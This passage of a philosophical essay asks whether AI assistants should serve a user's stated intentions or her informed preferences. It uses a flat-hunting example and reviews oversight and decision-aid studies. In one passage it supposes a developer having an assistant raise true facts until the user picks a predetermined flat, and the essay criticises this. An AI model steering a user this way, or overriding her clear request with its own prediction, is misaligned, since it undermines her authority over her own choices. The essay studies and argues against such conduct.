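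Sobel replies that people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors ask locals where to eat, and parents tell children they might like a food if they try it. A theory that counts every actual desire would also count desires a person disowns, such as a craving she wishes she didn't have, and these can feel more alien to her than a dish she hasn't tried yet.

Donald Hubin proposes a compromise, which Sobel discusses. Only a person's actual intrinsic desires count, the things she already wants for their own sake, and information helps her satisfy them. The ice-cream taster already wanted a flavor she would enjoy, and she learns which one that is by trying the samples. Enoch objects that Hubin must still explain why some actual desires count and others do not. But the compromise fits the heating bill example well, since Mara already wanted to keep her costs down.

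### Desires that information creates

Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again criticizing philosophers who think that our responses make normative claims true, yet privilege some of those responses over others.

Sobel's rationale explains this selectiveness well when information removes a desire, as it does for the woman and her sweetheart, but less well when information creates one, as in his pineapple example. Sobel starts with no desire for pineapple, so he has no false picture of it that led him to want the wrong thing, and it would be odd to say that he really wanted it all along. To explain why the new desire counts, he has to rely on his other claim, that people do not feel alienated from things they would like if they tried them.

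Dale Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked that it can play different roles in a subjectivist theory. For Dorsey, something is good for a person only if she actually values it, and idealization belongs in the account of what valuing is. To value something, she must now have a favorable attitude toward it that she would keep after fully considering what the thing might be like. Information can therefore show that she does not value something she thought she wanted, but it cannot by itself make something good for her if she doesn't yet care about it.

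On this view, Mara's two changes of mind have different standing. Learning about the heating bill removed her preference for A, and Dorsey and Sobel can both accept that change. Learning the journey times gave her a new preference for C. If she was already drawn to living near work, the assistant may have helped her see which flat she valued. If she had never thought about it, the assistant gave her a new concern, and Sobel would count the resulting preference but Dorsey would not.

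In *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin (2021) summarizes an earlier argument that subjectivists need not idealize at all. Lin rejects subjectivism, partly because of what nearly all versions of it imply about newborn babies, but thinks getting what one wants may still be one good among several.

A theory without idealization has to explain why it is bad for the man to drink from his glass when he doesn't know it contains bleach. *How to be a Subjectivist* (Sobel 2017) describes theories on which a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's desires, weighted by strength. On such a theory, drinking the bleach is bad for the man because it would frustrate almost everything else he wants, so there is no need to ask what he would want if he knew about the bleach. Sobel thinks that theories with and without idealization are closer than they seem, because both count only attitudes that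 are accurately informed about their objects.

In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen accepts Enoch's challenge but thinks Sobel's answer is too narrow. At best it justifies one part of an account of a person's own good, and it cannot explain why we also defer to improved judges about morality or art. Kauppinen borrows a broader answer from David Hume and Adam Smith. When people act on their immediate responses, they get into trouble by their own standards, from garish wallpaper to a broken marriage. So they learn to discount responses formed in some conditions and rely on others. The ideal perspective is the one that most reliably keeps them out of trouble, whether or not it tracks an independent truth.

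Kauppinen suggests different perspectives for different kinds of problems: an impartial spectator for conflicts between people, an experienced and unprejudiced critic for art, and an informed advisor for a person's own interests.

This gives Mara a reason she can recognize for accepting help, especially if a heating bill has surprised her before. But once she knows enough to avoid choices she would be unhappy with, Kauppinen's argument gives her no reason to want more information. The assistant also has to know what kind of trouble she wants to avoid. If it tells her how her choice will affect other renters in the area, it may be helping her make a moral decision when she wanted help with a personal one.

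### Why a procedure should leave every answer open

In the 2017 paper, Sobel distinguishes two ways of idealizing a preference. A procedural idealization improves how a person forms the preference, for example by giving her accurate forecasts or making her preferences coherent. A substantive idealization restricts what she can prefer, for example by requiring her to want things that are worth wanting regardless of her own motives.

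Subjectivists can use only procedural idealizations. If a theorist stipulates that anyone who is properly informed prefers health to wealth, then health is good for Mara because the theorist thinks it worth preferring, and her own preference plays no part. Sobel therefore says that a procedure should not directly rule out any option. For example, a taste test may well end with nobody choosing garlic ice cream, but the tester should not exclude garlic on the grounds that no sensible person could like it.

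A procedure that leaves every answer open can still be arbitrary. Counting only the desires people have on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or when on heroin would exclude no option in advance, but it would do nothing to reveal what a person cares about. Sobel requires a procedure that is in fact well designed to reveal this. He adds that people can be wrong about which procedures reveal their own concerns, so Mara's objection to a briefing would not prove that the briefing was bad.

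An open procedure can also lead to disturbing answers. Derek Parfit imagines someone who deliberates perfectly and still has no motivation to avoid future agony. Allan Gibbard imagines an anorexic with entirely coherent preferences who cannot stand being plump enough to stay alive. Anyone who thinks these people must be mistaken has a reason to add a substantive requirement, but adding one means giving up the view that their preferences settle what is good for them.

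Sobel accepts that subjectivists need a response to such cases. He argues that their view is most convincing about matters of mere taste, such as a preference for flannel pajamas over cotton ones. If someone knows what both are like and prefers flannel, it is hard to deny that her preference is what makes flannel better for her.

An assistant can break Sobel's rule even if no one has explicitly forbidden an answer. Suppose a developer is sure that sensible people would choose B, and so has the assistant keep raising considerations until Mara chooses it. Everything the assistant tells her may be true, but the briefing can end only with B, so the developer has ruled out C. It would be better to decide beforehand what the briefing will cover, such as the cost, size and journey time of each flat, and to stop there whichever flat she prefers. This would serve part of the same purpose as the double-blind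 conditions in the ice-cream test.

### Where the user's response settles the answer

If an AI system cites a court case that never happened or writes a program that deletes the wrong files, it has made an error even if the user doesn't notice or finds the output convincing. An assistant that points out such errors helps her judge the output more accurately. Developers can check whether this help works by comparing people's verdicts with the facts, as Shi and colleagues did.

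The watch rationale does not apply when the user's own response settles the matter. Suppose Mara asks for a speech to give at her brother's wedding and gets a warm draft and a dry one. She wants a speech that sounds right to her, and she prefers the dry one. If the assistant tells her that better-informed people prefer warmth, it treats her taste as mistaken, although there is no independent fact for her taste to get wrong.

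Only Sobel's rationale applies here, and it supports more modest help. The assistant can tell her that the best joke depends on a story most of the guests have never heard, or suggest that she read both drafts aloud. If she still prefers the dry draft once she knows what giving each speech would be like, she has no mistake to correct.

Developers can also test this kind of help, but they would have to check whether Mara's picture of the options was accurate rather than whether her verdict matched a reference answer. They could ask her after the wedding whether the speech went as she had expected, or after a month in the flat whether the journey was what she had imagined. If not, the briefing may have left something out. Regret alone would be weaker evidence, because her tastes could have changed since she decided.

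The same feature of an output can call for either rationale, depending on what the user wants the output for. If Mara writes to a landlord to get a lower rent, whether a friendly tone helps is a factual question, and an assistant may know more about it than she does. If she mainly wants the message to sound like her, she is the judge of its tone. An assistant that corrects the tone of every draft without knowing her purpose will sometimes overrule her taste.

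Google DeepMind's standard makes no such distinction. Shah and colleagues write of reflecting on the "correct" decision and of people "correctly" endorsing the system's outputs, which presupposes an answer independent of the judge's response. That assumption suits the flawed contract but is hard to apply to the wedding speech. If "correct" there just means whatever Mara would endorse after enough reflection, reflection cannot make her verdict more reliable, because there is no independent answer for it to match. If it means more than that, someone else could know better than Mara which speech she should prefer.

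DeepMind's two conditions also don't fit Sobel's rationale very well. Mara could understand exactly why the system included a joke and still have no idea how it will sound in a room full of her relatives. On Sobel's view, unlimited reflection helps only if it gives her a more accurate picture, and he had argued in 1994 that nobody could have an accurate picture of every life open to them.

Shah and colleagues could reply that the correct decision is the one that fits what the user intended when she made her request, which may differ from what she wants now. Her later verdict could then be right or wrong about that intention, even in matters of taste. But this reply works only if Mara had a definite tone in mind for the speech before she read the two drafts.

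## From informed preference to the user's intention

We need to know what an intention is, and how much of one the user had when making the request, before we can say whether an assisted judgment such as Mara's verdict on the wedding speech reveals what the user intended.

### Intentions as commitments

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), describes an intention as a commitment to act. Many philosophers had hoped to explain intentions entirely in terms of desires and beliefs. On that approach, a man signaling for a cab raises his arm because he wants to signal and believes that raising his arm will do it. Bratman starts instead with intentions about the future, such as a traveler's plan to fly home on Sunday, and asks why people form them. One reason is that deliberation takes time, so people settle some questions in advance. They also need to coordinate,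 since the traveler's wife can arrange to meet him only if she can count on him to be on the plane.

Such intentions usually belong to plans with gaps in them. The traveler knows that he will fly home on Sunday evening but not how he will get to the airport. His plan requires him to find a way there, and it also rules out some options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. A cab and a bus would both fit his plans, so he weighs speed and convenience against cost. If he picks the cab, he is carrying out his intention to fly home, but he had no intention of taking a cab until he chose it.

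Mara's request for the cheapest flat within 30 minutes of her work expresses an intention of this sort. She has decided to pay as little as possible and to limit her journey, but she may not have decided how long a lease she wants. The limit is also vague, because "within 30 minutes" might or might not include the walk from the station, and she may never have thought about it. Her intention can be more definite than her words, or just as indefinite.

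An informed preference is a different kind of thing, as we can see by writing the two claims side by side:

- **Intention:** when she makes her request, S intends x.
- **Informed preference:** if S had accurate, relevant information and thought carefully, S would prefer y.

Only the first claim describes a decision S has made. The second describes what she would favor under other conditions, and neither follows from the other. David turned on his radio without knowing about the music festival near his apartment. He might prefer to go if he knew about it, but he can hardly intend to go to a festival he has never heard of.

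A person can also intend something that she would give up if she knew more. Bratman imagines deciding to go to the theater instead of a piano concert. At the theater, he finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, although he can afford them. In another version, he learns on the way that a string quartet is playing too. Bratman calls this a would-change case, because he might reasonably change his mind if he stopped to reconsider. He argues that it can still be reasonable to see the play, since reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, and a slightly better evening may not be worth the trouble.

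Would-change cases show that what someone would choose on reconsidering can differ from what she intends. If the two were always the same, reconsidering would never change an intention. This does not mean that Mara should ignore what an assistant has told her. Once she has heard about the shorter journey from flat C and thought it over, she has already done most of the work of reconsidering.

Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems desirable given what a person knows so far. On this view, a better-informed report should replace an earlier one. Bratman objects that the view leaves out the reasons people have for sticking to their plans. Davidson's view could give a developer a reason to act on Mara's latest verdict, but it would not make that verdict evidence of what she intended when she asked, because a new report doesn't show what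 the old one contained.

### The man who wants gin

Some changes of verdict do reveal a person's original intention. The clearest example is the original version of the petrol case that Manne and Hyun discuss. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. If he does drink it, his false belief explains why, and he acts rationally relative to that belief.

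Williams points out that we can describe what the man wants in two ways. We can say that he wants to drink gin and wrongly thinks that drinking this will satisfy that desire, or that he wants to drink what is in this bottle, but only because he thinks it is gin. When someone tells him the bottle contains petrol, he no longer wants to drink what is in it, but he still wants gin and can look for another bottle.

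Mara's approval of flat A works the same way. She wanted A only because she thought it was the cheapest, and she still wants the cheapest flat after she learns about the heating. That aim determines which fact matters and what follows from it, so she does not have to weigh anything and the assistant does not have to guess what she cares about. We therefore hardly need Sobel's account, which explains what a person "really wants" by asking whether her desire fits the option as it is.

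### Four ways a verdict can change

Few changes of mind are this simple. Each row of the table is a separate case. Suppose Mara has approved flat A in the first row and flat B in each of the others.

| Kind of change | What happens | Mara's new verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected means | She learns that heating brings the cost of A to £1,290 | Rejects A for B |
| Completed gap | She learns that the journey from B takes 36 minutes at rush hour, and the journey from C takes 15 | Rejects B for C |
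| New consideration | She learns that B is above a bar that is noisy until two in the morning | Rejects B for C |
| New end | While thinking about the commute, she decides to leave her job | Rejects all three |

In all four cases she has a new verdict, and she may be better informed or have thought more carefully. Only the corrected means is plainly a discovery about what she had asked for. Flat B already fitted her request, and she could have found this out by adding up the costs herself. A developer who looked only at the verdicts would see four corrections.

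Whether filling a gap reveals her intention depends on what she had in mind. Her 30-minute limit did not specify a time of day. Suppose she set it because she has to be at her desk at nine every morning. She then meant her morning commute rather than a journey at noon, and the assistant helped her say so by specifying the time. B is too far away, and C is the cheapest flat within the limit, at £1,260 compared with £1,290 for A.

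But suppose she can choose her hours and had never thought about when she would travel. She now has to decide whether the limit applies at rush hour. As with the traveler's choice between the cab and the bus, her earlier intention allows either answer. Williams gives another example of this reasoning, in which someone who wants an entertaining evening works out what would make for one. If a friend suggests bowling and she likes the idea, she now intends to go bowling. It would be odd to say she had intended it before the friend spoke.

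In both versions, Mara may sincerely tell the assistant that she "meant rush hour". A developer could ask her whether the system misunderstood her when it gave the answer she rejected, or whether she should have been clearer. If she says she should have been clearer, the system did nothing wrong by picking B. Treating her new verdict as proof of a mistake would train the reward model to penalize a reasonable reading of her request.

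Her decision to leave her job reveals even less about the original request. She had intended to live near her work and has now given up that plan, perhaps wisely. A long discussion can produce such a change so gradually that neither she nor the assistant notices when she abandons her original aim.

People can later approve of a choice that they did not originally intend to make. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) describe Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refuses a transplant although she knows that she is likely to die within months without it. They adapt the story from the British case of Hannah Jones, who later accepted a transplant and said at 18 that she was glad to have changed her mind. Her gladness is good evidence that the transplant benefited her, but not that she intended to have one when she was refusing it.

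### The noise that Mara never mentioned

The bar under flat B is the hardest of the four cases. Mara cared about quiet before the assistant said anything, so the assistant has not given her a new goal, but she did not ask for a quiet flat.

Williams discusses a similar problem about reasons. He allows that a person can have a reason without knowing it, because he is ignorant of some fact that would move him if he knew it. But the relevance of that fact to his actions has to be "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise we should say only that he would have a reason if he knew the fact. Williams does not define this limit exactly, but he suggests that it depends on whether the person's ignorance helps to explain what he does.

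Suppose Mara is a light sleeper who is moving because her present flat is noisy. Her ignorance of the bar is then a large part of why she approved B. Suppose instead that quiet, like a balcony, is something she would like but doesn't need. She approved B because it was cheap, and she might have approved it even if the listing had mentioned the bar, so her ignorance explains much less of her decision.

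Williams's test is a good start, but it concerns reasons, and a person can have a reason to do something without intending to do it. As Williams says, someone can have reason to do many things that he has stronger reasons not to do. The light sleeper has a reason to avoid B, but we still need to know whether her intention excluded it.

Bratman's traveler intended to fly home. That intention had nothing to do with his friend, yet he could not take the afternoon limousine, because his plans had to fit together. So we should ask whether a noisy flat conflicts with anything Mara had already settled. If she is moving in order to sleep, it does. The assistant has then revealed a condition she took for granted, and B was the wrong answer to her request even though her words allowed it. If she merely dislikes noise, the bar is a drawback to weigh against the £40 a month that B would save her, and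 she has to make a new decision about how much quiet is worth.

To find out which it is, the assistant could ask whether she would want to see a flat like B if it were £200 cheaper. If she says it should never have been in the results, quiet was probably a condition. If she hesitates, noise was probably one drawback among several. The test is imperfect because people will give up almost any condition for a large enough discount, and a vivid account of the bar could lead her to adopt a firm condition on the spot. Evidence from before the briefing is better. If she told the system last week that she was moving because of the neighbors' parties, the assistant doesn't need to rely on how she now remembers her intention.

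Developers need to check whether a user's intention covers noise, even though nearly everyone prefers a quiet bedroom. Williams notes that when a man denies any interest in his health, we may still say he has reason to take his medicine, because we think that "really at some level he must want to be well". We may be right about him, but an assistant could say the same about any user and anything that most people want. If every common preference were part of every intention, a request for the cheapest flat would be no different from a request for the best one.

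There is less reason to count Flat C's shorter journey as part of Mara's original intention than to count the noise. She chose C over B to save 16 minutes each way, but she had already considered journey times when she made her request. She set a limit of 30 minutes, and B was within it. Choosing C also meant giving up the one thing she had clearly settled, which was to rent the cheapest flat. C may well be her informed preference, but it is not the flat she asked the system to find.

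### Decisions for patients who cannot speak

Doctors often have to act for patients who cannot say what they want, and medical ethics has developed separate standards for what a patient decided, what she would decide and what would be good for her. These correspond roughly to the intentions, informed preferences and interests in Gabriel's list. The standards usually apply in that order. Clinicians first look for the patient's known wishes, such as those in an advance directive, a document she wrote while she could still make her own choices. If they find none, a surrogate, usually a relative, uses substituted judgment and tries to make the decision the patient would have made. Where there is no basis for that, as with a young child who has never been able to make such decisions, clinicians go by the patient's best interests.

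*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a national survey in which US physicians largely agreed that surrogates should put what the patient would have wanted ahead of her best interests. But it also cites research in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on her preferences, which suggests that this principle is hard to follow in practice.

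Wilkinson and colleagues divide substituted judgment into a counterfactual question and a normative claim. The question is what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity, and the claim is that others ought to act on the answer. The distinction applies to AI systems too, because even a perfect prediction of Mara's informed preference might not give anyone a reason to act on that preference instead of her request. Doctors turn to the counterfactual question when they lack an instruction, whereas an assistant that overrides a clear request with a prediction of what the user would want if informed puts the prediction ahead of the instruction.

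Surrogates also find the counterfactual question hard to answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Researchers gave patients hypothetical scenarios and asked which treatments they would want, then asked the surrogates to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand.

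Another review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a similar average but less reason to doubt that discussion helps. The studies it lists found rates of agreement from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one of them, from 1994, earlier discussion was associated with noticeably higher accuracy. Surrogates' recommendations may also partly reflect their own values and their assumptions about life with dementia, as they seemed to in a study described in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026).

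A crude rule can predict a patient's choice as well as a relative can. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest. The rule uses no information about the individual patient, so a prediction can often match her choice without drawing on anything she thought or said.

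### What AI preference predictors add

Researchers have begun to build predictors with machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It compared three models, one trained on demographic data, one on the kind of data found in health records, and one on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

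This is a real achievement, but we should not read it as a small improvement on the 68% from the 2006 review, because Starke and colleagues predicted the answer to a single question, whereas the review covered many treatments and illnesses. Accuracy also depends on how evenly people's answers split. If seven in ten people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 70% of the time.

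In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious proposal. They would further train a language model on material such as a patient's own emails, interviews and health records, so that it could predict her choices from her values and not just from her age or sex. They had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. Some critics doubt that such a model could understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment, even if nobody knows why. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a stricter view, on which respecting a patient requires deciding for the reasons she would have relied on, not just reaching the right answer.

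Earp and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction is hard to check. An unconscious patient cannot confirm it, and she may die without regaining capacity. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Researchers therefore test predictors on people who can still answer hypothetical questions. After a briefing, Mara is in some ways like the patient who recovers. She can tell us what she wants, but the briefing may have changed her.

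*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that personalized predictors are unnecessary when the patient's messages contain clear evidence of her wishes, because doctors and relatives should then read the messages themselves, along with their dates and context. The paper considers predictors unhelpful when there is no such evidence, because the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population and may present the result in the patient's own style. For instance, it might predict that she would refuse life support based on how often she orders Chinese food and watches horror films. Marchegiani would rather have AI find the relevant statements and show them word for word.

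The dilemma leaves out the many cases where the evidence falls between a clear statement and none. Someone's remarks about pain, independence and religion might together support a prediction that no single remark would. But Marchegiani is right that relatives need to know where a prediction comes from, and so does Mara. An assistant that finds her old message about the neighbors' parties has recovered part of her intention. If it knows only that most people dislike living above bars, it is supplying a likely preference and should say so or ask her.

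Unlike these patients, Mara can state her intentions herself. Before she sees any flats, a developer could ask her to write down why she is moving and which conditions a flat must meet. This would work much like an advance directive and have the same weakness. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that directives often fail to address the circumstances a patient ends up in. Mara would probably write down 30 minutes, but she might not think of the rush hour or the bar.

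## Supplying facts to the evaluator

An assistant could tell Mara about the rush hour and the bar before she chooses a flat. This seems like the least intrusive kind of help, because it leaves the decision to her. Sidgwick and Harsanyi imagined someone who has all the relevant facts at once, but an assistant has only a few lines and a reader with limited patience, so it has to leave most of the facts out.

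### Ten facts and room for three

Suppose Mara has ruled out flat A, and the assistant knows ten facts that might help her choose between B and C. Four favor B, four favor C, and the other two could count either way.

| In favor of B | In favor of C | Depends on the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| B costs £40 a month less | C is 16 minutes closer to work each way | C comes with furniture and B does not |
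| B has a balcony | B is above a bar that is noisy until two in the morning | B has a gas cooker and C has an electric one |
| Mara could leave B at a month's notice, but C has a one-year lease | C has a washing machine and B does not | |
| C is on the fourth floor with no lift | B's landlord is slow to make repairs | |

If the assistant has room for three facts, it can choose them in 120 ways:

10! / (3! × 7!) = 120

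The assistant can put each set of three facts in six orders, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible briefings. In one, it tells Mara that B is £40 cheaper, that she could leave it with a month's notice, and that C comes with furniture. She takes B. In another, it tells her that C is 16 minutes closer to work, that B is above a noisy bar, and that C comes with furniture. She takes C. Both briefings are accurate, and after either one Mara could say she had made an informed choice.

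This can happen even if the assistant isn't trying to steer her. A briefing is one-sided if it includes something in favor of one flat and nothing in favor of the other. A briefing includes nothing in favor of C if all three of its facts come from the six in the other two columns, and there are 20 such briefings. Another 20 include nothing in favor of B. So an assistant that picked its facts at random would give Mara a one-sided briefing a third of the time.

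Counting presentations also ignores their wording. B would save her £40 a month, and describing that as £480 a year makes it sound like a good reason to take B. But C would save her about 11 hours of travel in a month with 21 working days, and describing the same £40 as roughly £3.60 for each hour gained makes C sound like a bargain.

Gehlbach, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, ran an experiment with much the same structure. They asked 1,261 people in the United States to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and to recommend whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one set of arguments. Of those who read everything, 55% recommended merging. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people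 who read only the case for merging and 32 points lower among those who read only the case against, so the choice of facts changed it by about 65 points.

Half of the people given one-sided articles then read the arguments they had missed, and about a third of them changed their recommendation. None of the participants had anything at stake in the school, and Mara may have firmer views about where she wants to live. Still, the effect is large for an article that contained no false statements about the case.

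### Whether "complete information" can be neutral

One response is to keep adding facts until the briefing is complete. Some economists have appealed to a similar ideal. Conventional welfare economics aims to satisfy people's preferences, which it assumes are coherent. If they aren't, one remedy is to satisfy people's ideal preferences instead. McQuillin and Sugden (2012) review this problem in *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*. Fumagalli reports that they call the concepts of complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative", meaning that nobody can specify them without making value judgments.

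Taken literally, complete information about flat B would include the number of bricks in its walls and the name of everyone who has ever slept there. Nobody could take all of this in, and hardly any of it would help, so "complete" has to mean that nothing relevant is missing. But calling a fact relevant to a choice implies that it should make a difference, and whether it should depends on what is worth caring about. An assistant that mentions the bar but omits the bricks has assumed that sleep matters more than how many bricks are in the walls. We barely notice the assumption because almost everyone shares it.

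A defender of informed preferences can reply that a fact is relevant if learning it could change which option best serves one of Mara's aims. Deciding what is relevant still involves value judgments, but they are hers. Fumagalli's flexible standard of information fits this reply.

He also describes the economist Douglas Bernheim's definition of error, which avoids asking what people ought to want. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person's understanding of her options conflicts with information available to her, and she would have chosen something else without that misunderstanding. Mara's approval of A meets both conditions, because the listing gave the cost of heating and she switched to B as soon as she took it into account.

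*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that economists who correct people's preferences in such ways assume that everyone has an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences are hidden by errors. Fumagalli answers that we can state the conditions a preference must meet without supposing that the person already had it. This is a good defense of informed preferences, but it doesn't support a developer's claim that more facts will reveal what Mara wanted from the start.

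How well the assistant can use Mara's aims to select facts depends on how definite those aims are. Only one of the ten facts, the £40 difference in cost, affects which flat meets her original request. The assistant can select that fact without deciding what she should value.

Suppose she asks instead which flat she should take. All ten facts might bear on something she wants, and she has not said how much a balcony matters compared with a washing machine. To pick the three facts that matter most, the assistant would need to know how she weighs them. If it knew that, it could work out which flat she would choose and would hardly need to brief her. So McQuillin and Sugden's objection is weak when a briefing serves a definite aim, but strong when it is supposed to tell a person everything that matters.

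### Experiments with an answer key

Most experiments on AI assistance use questions with known answers. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find bugs in code, also helped individual reviewers perform better. But Shi and colleagues point out that reviewers working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also conclude from several studies that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not. One of these studies, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in 2024, used weaker language models as judges, so it is only indirect evidence about people.

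The experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* are more informative about supplying facts, because the researchers varied what the assistant showed. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether the AI could still help people judge these sentences.

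Each group of raters received either no assistance or one of nine kinds. Some raters saw only search results, while others also saw passages the AI had selected as evidence. Others saw the AI's reasoning, verdict, confidence, or some combination of these. One group saw a debate over whether the sentence was accurate, with one argument for each side.

Only the search results with selected passages significantly improved raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict was correct, these passages raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the passages and 61.5% without them, not a significant difference. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together did even better when the AI was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The debate made no significant difference in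 either case, perhaps because raters ignored it.

Search results alone brought no significant improvement either, so the AI seems to have helped by picking out useful passages. A person with many documents and little time needs someone to select from them, even though the arithmetic of Mara's ten facts might make any selection look suspect. She also seems to keep more of her own judgment when shown a quotation than when shown a conclusion with an argument for it.

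When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the selected passages no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%. An assistant that supplies the same facts to everyone will therefore give some people help they no longer need.

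Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried other kinds of help on a wider range of questions. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. In one condition, people saw the two answers that the model GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People also tended to choose the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

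In another condition, the model divided each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest of these to people. This failed completely on conversations in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. The model produced questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening. Each might be reasonable, but none was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, which was the only thing the raters had to judge. An assistant could similarly give Mara three accurate facts about kitchens that leave out what she has to judge.

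Shi and colleagues took some of these problems into account. Their assistant offered three possible answers in random order and did not say which one it favored. When its favorite was wrong and another of the three was right, raters who chose from the list still picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive AI and 16% of the time on Attune, a set of questions about people's preferences. Each answer came with a rationale, and the assistant may have written a more convincing one for the answer it favored. If so, hiding its favorite was not enough, because the rationales still led raters to it.

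The results also depended on the information available to the assistant. On a set of factual search questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with the three suggested answers than without help, and this assistant could not search the web. On questions about when laws and medical guidance call for treating groups differently, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with help. Participants may not have been randomly assigned, so some of these differences may reflect who took part.

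All these experiments have an answer key, so they test accuracy rather than fidelity to a user's intention. Attune is the closest to an exception, because its key records which reply the original participant preferred in each of 800 pairs taken from conversations. But the raters had to predict a stranger's preference without some of the earlier conversation that the stranger had seen. Their task was more like a relative deciding for a patient than Mara judging a flat for herself.

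If people are the authority on their own preferences, accuracy scores are of little use for detecting a briefing that changes what Mara prefers, because she is the authority on both her old preference and her new one. A better test would check users' verdicts from before and after a briefing against the conditions they wrote down at the start. If the briefing helps users express their intentions, their later verdicts should fit those conditions better than their earlier ones.

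### Decisions that depend on a patient's values

Medical researchers have long studied choices with no single correct answer. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains a decision, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out which matter most to her. The latest review of decision aids from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, including whether to have cancer screening or a joint replacement.

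The result closest to our question is that people who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as those who received usual care to make an informed choice that fitted their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). Only 21 of the trials measured this, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate. They are more confident that the aids improve knowledge, by an average of 11.9 points out of 100.

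Trials most often assess the match between a patient's choice and her values with a questionnaire on what she knows about an option, her attitude toward it, and whether she takes it up. Having a screening test counts as an informed choice consistent with her values if she is well informed and favors screening. Declining the test also counts if she is well informed and opposes screening. Because no option is correct for everyone, the measure leaves open which choice is right for a patient, as Sobel thought a procedure should.

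But part of the improvement may come from knowledge alone. Suppose a patient favors screening and would have been screened anyway. If a decision aid teaches her enough to pass the knowledge test, her choice counts as informed, although neither her attitude nor her decision has changed. So the figure of 1.75 does not measure how often the aids brought a choice into line with the patient's values.

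Researchers usually measure attitudes after patients have used the aid, so they cannot tell whether it revealed the patients' values or changed them. If a man who favored screening reads about false alarms, turns against it and declines the test, the researchers count a success because his choice matches his new attitude. That is reasonable for a clinic, which wants patients to act on their considered views. But a developer who used the same measure for Mara's flats would record a success whether she chose B after one briefing or C after the other.

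Some decision aids also include exercises that ask patients directly what matters to them. *Clarifying Values*, a review of 33 articles on trials of such exercises, found that they reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by 4 percentage points. The most successful method was multicriteria decision analysis, in which a person typically says how much each feature matters and a formula combines her weights into a score for each option. For Mara's two flats, with just cost and travel time to consider, the comparison comes down to this:

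C scores higher than B if and only if (value of 32 minutes saved per working day) > (value of £40 per month)

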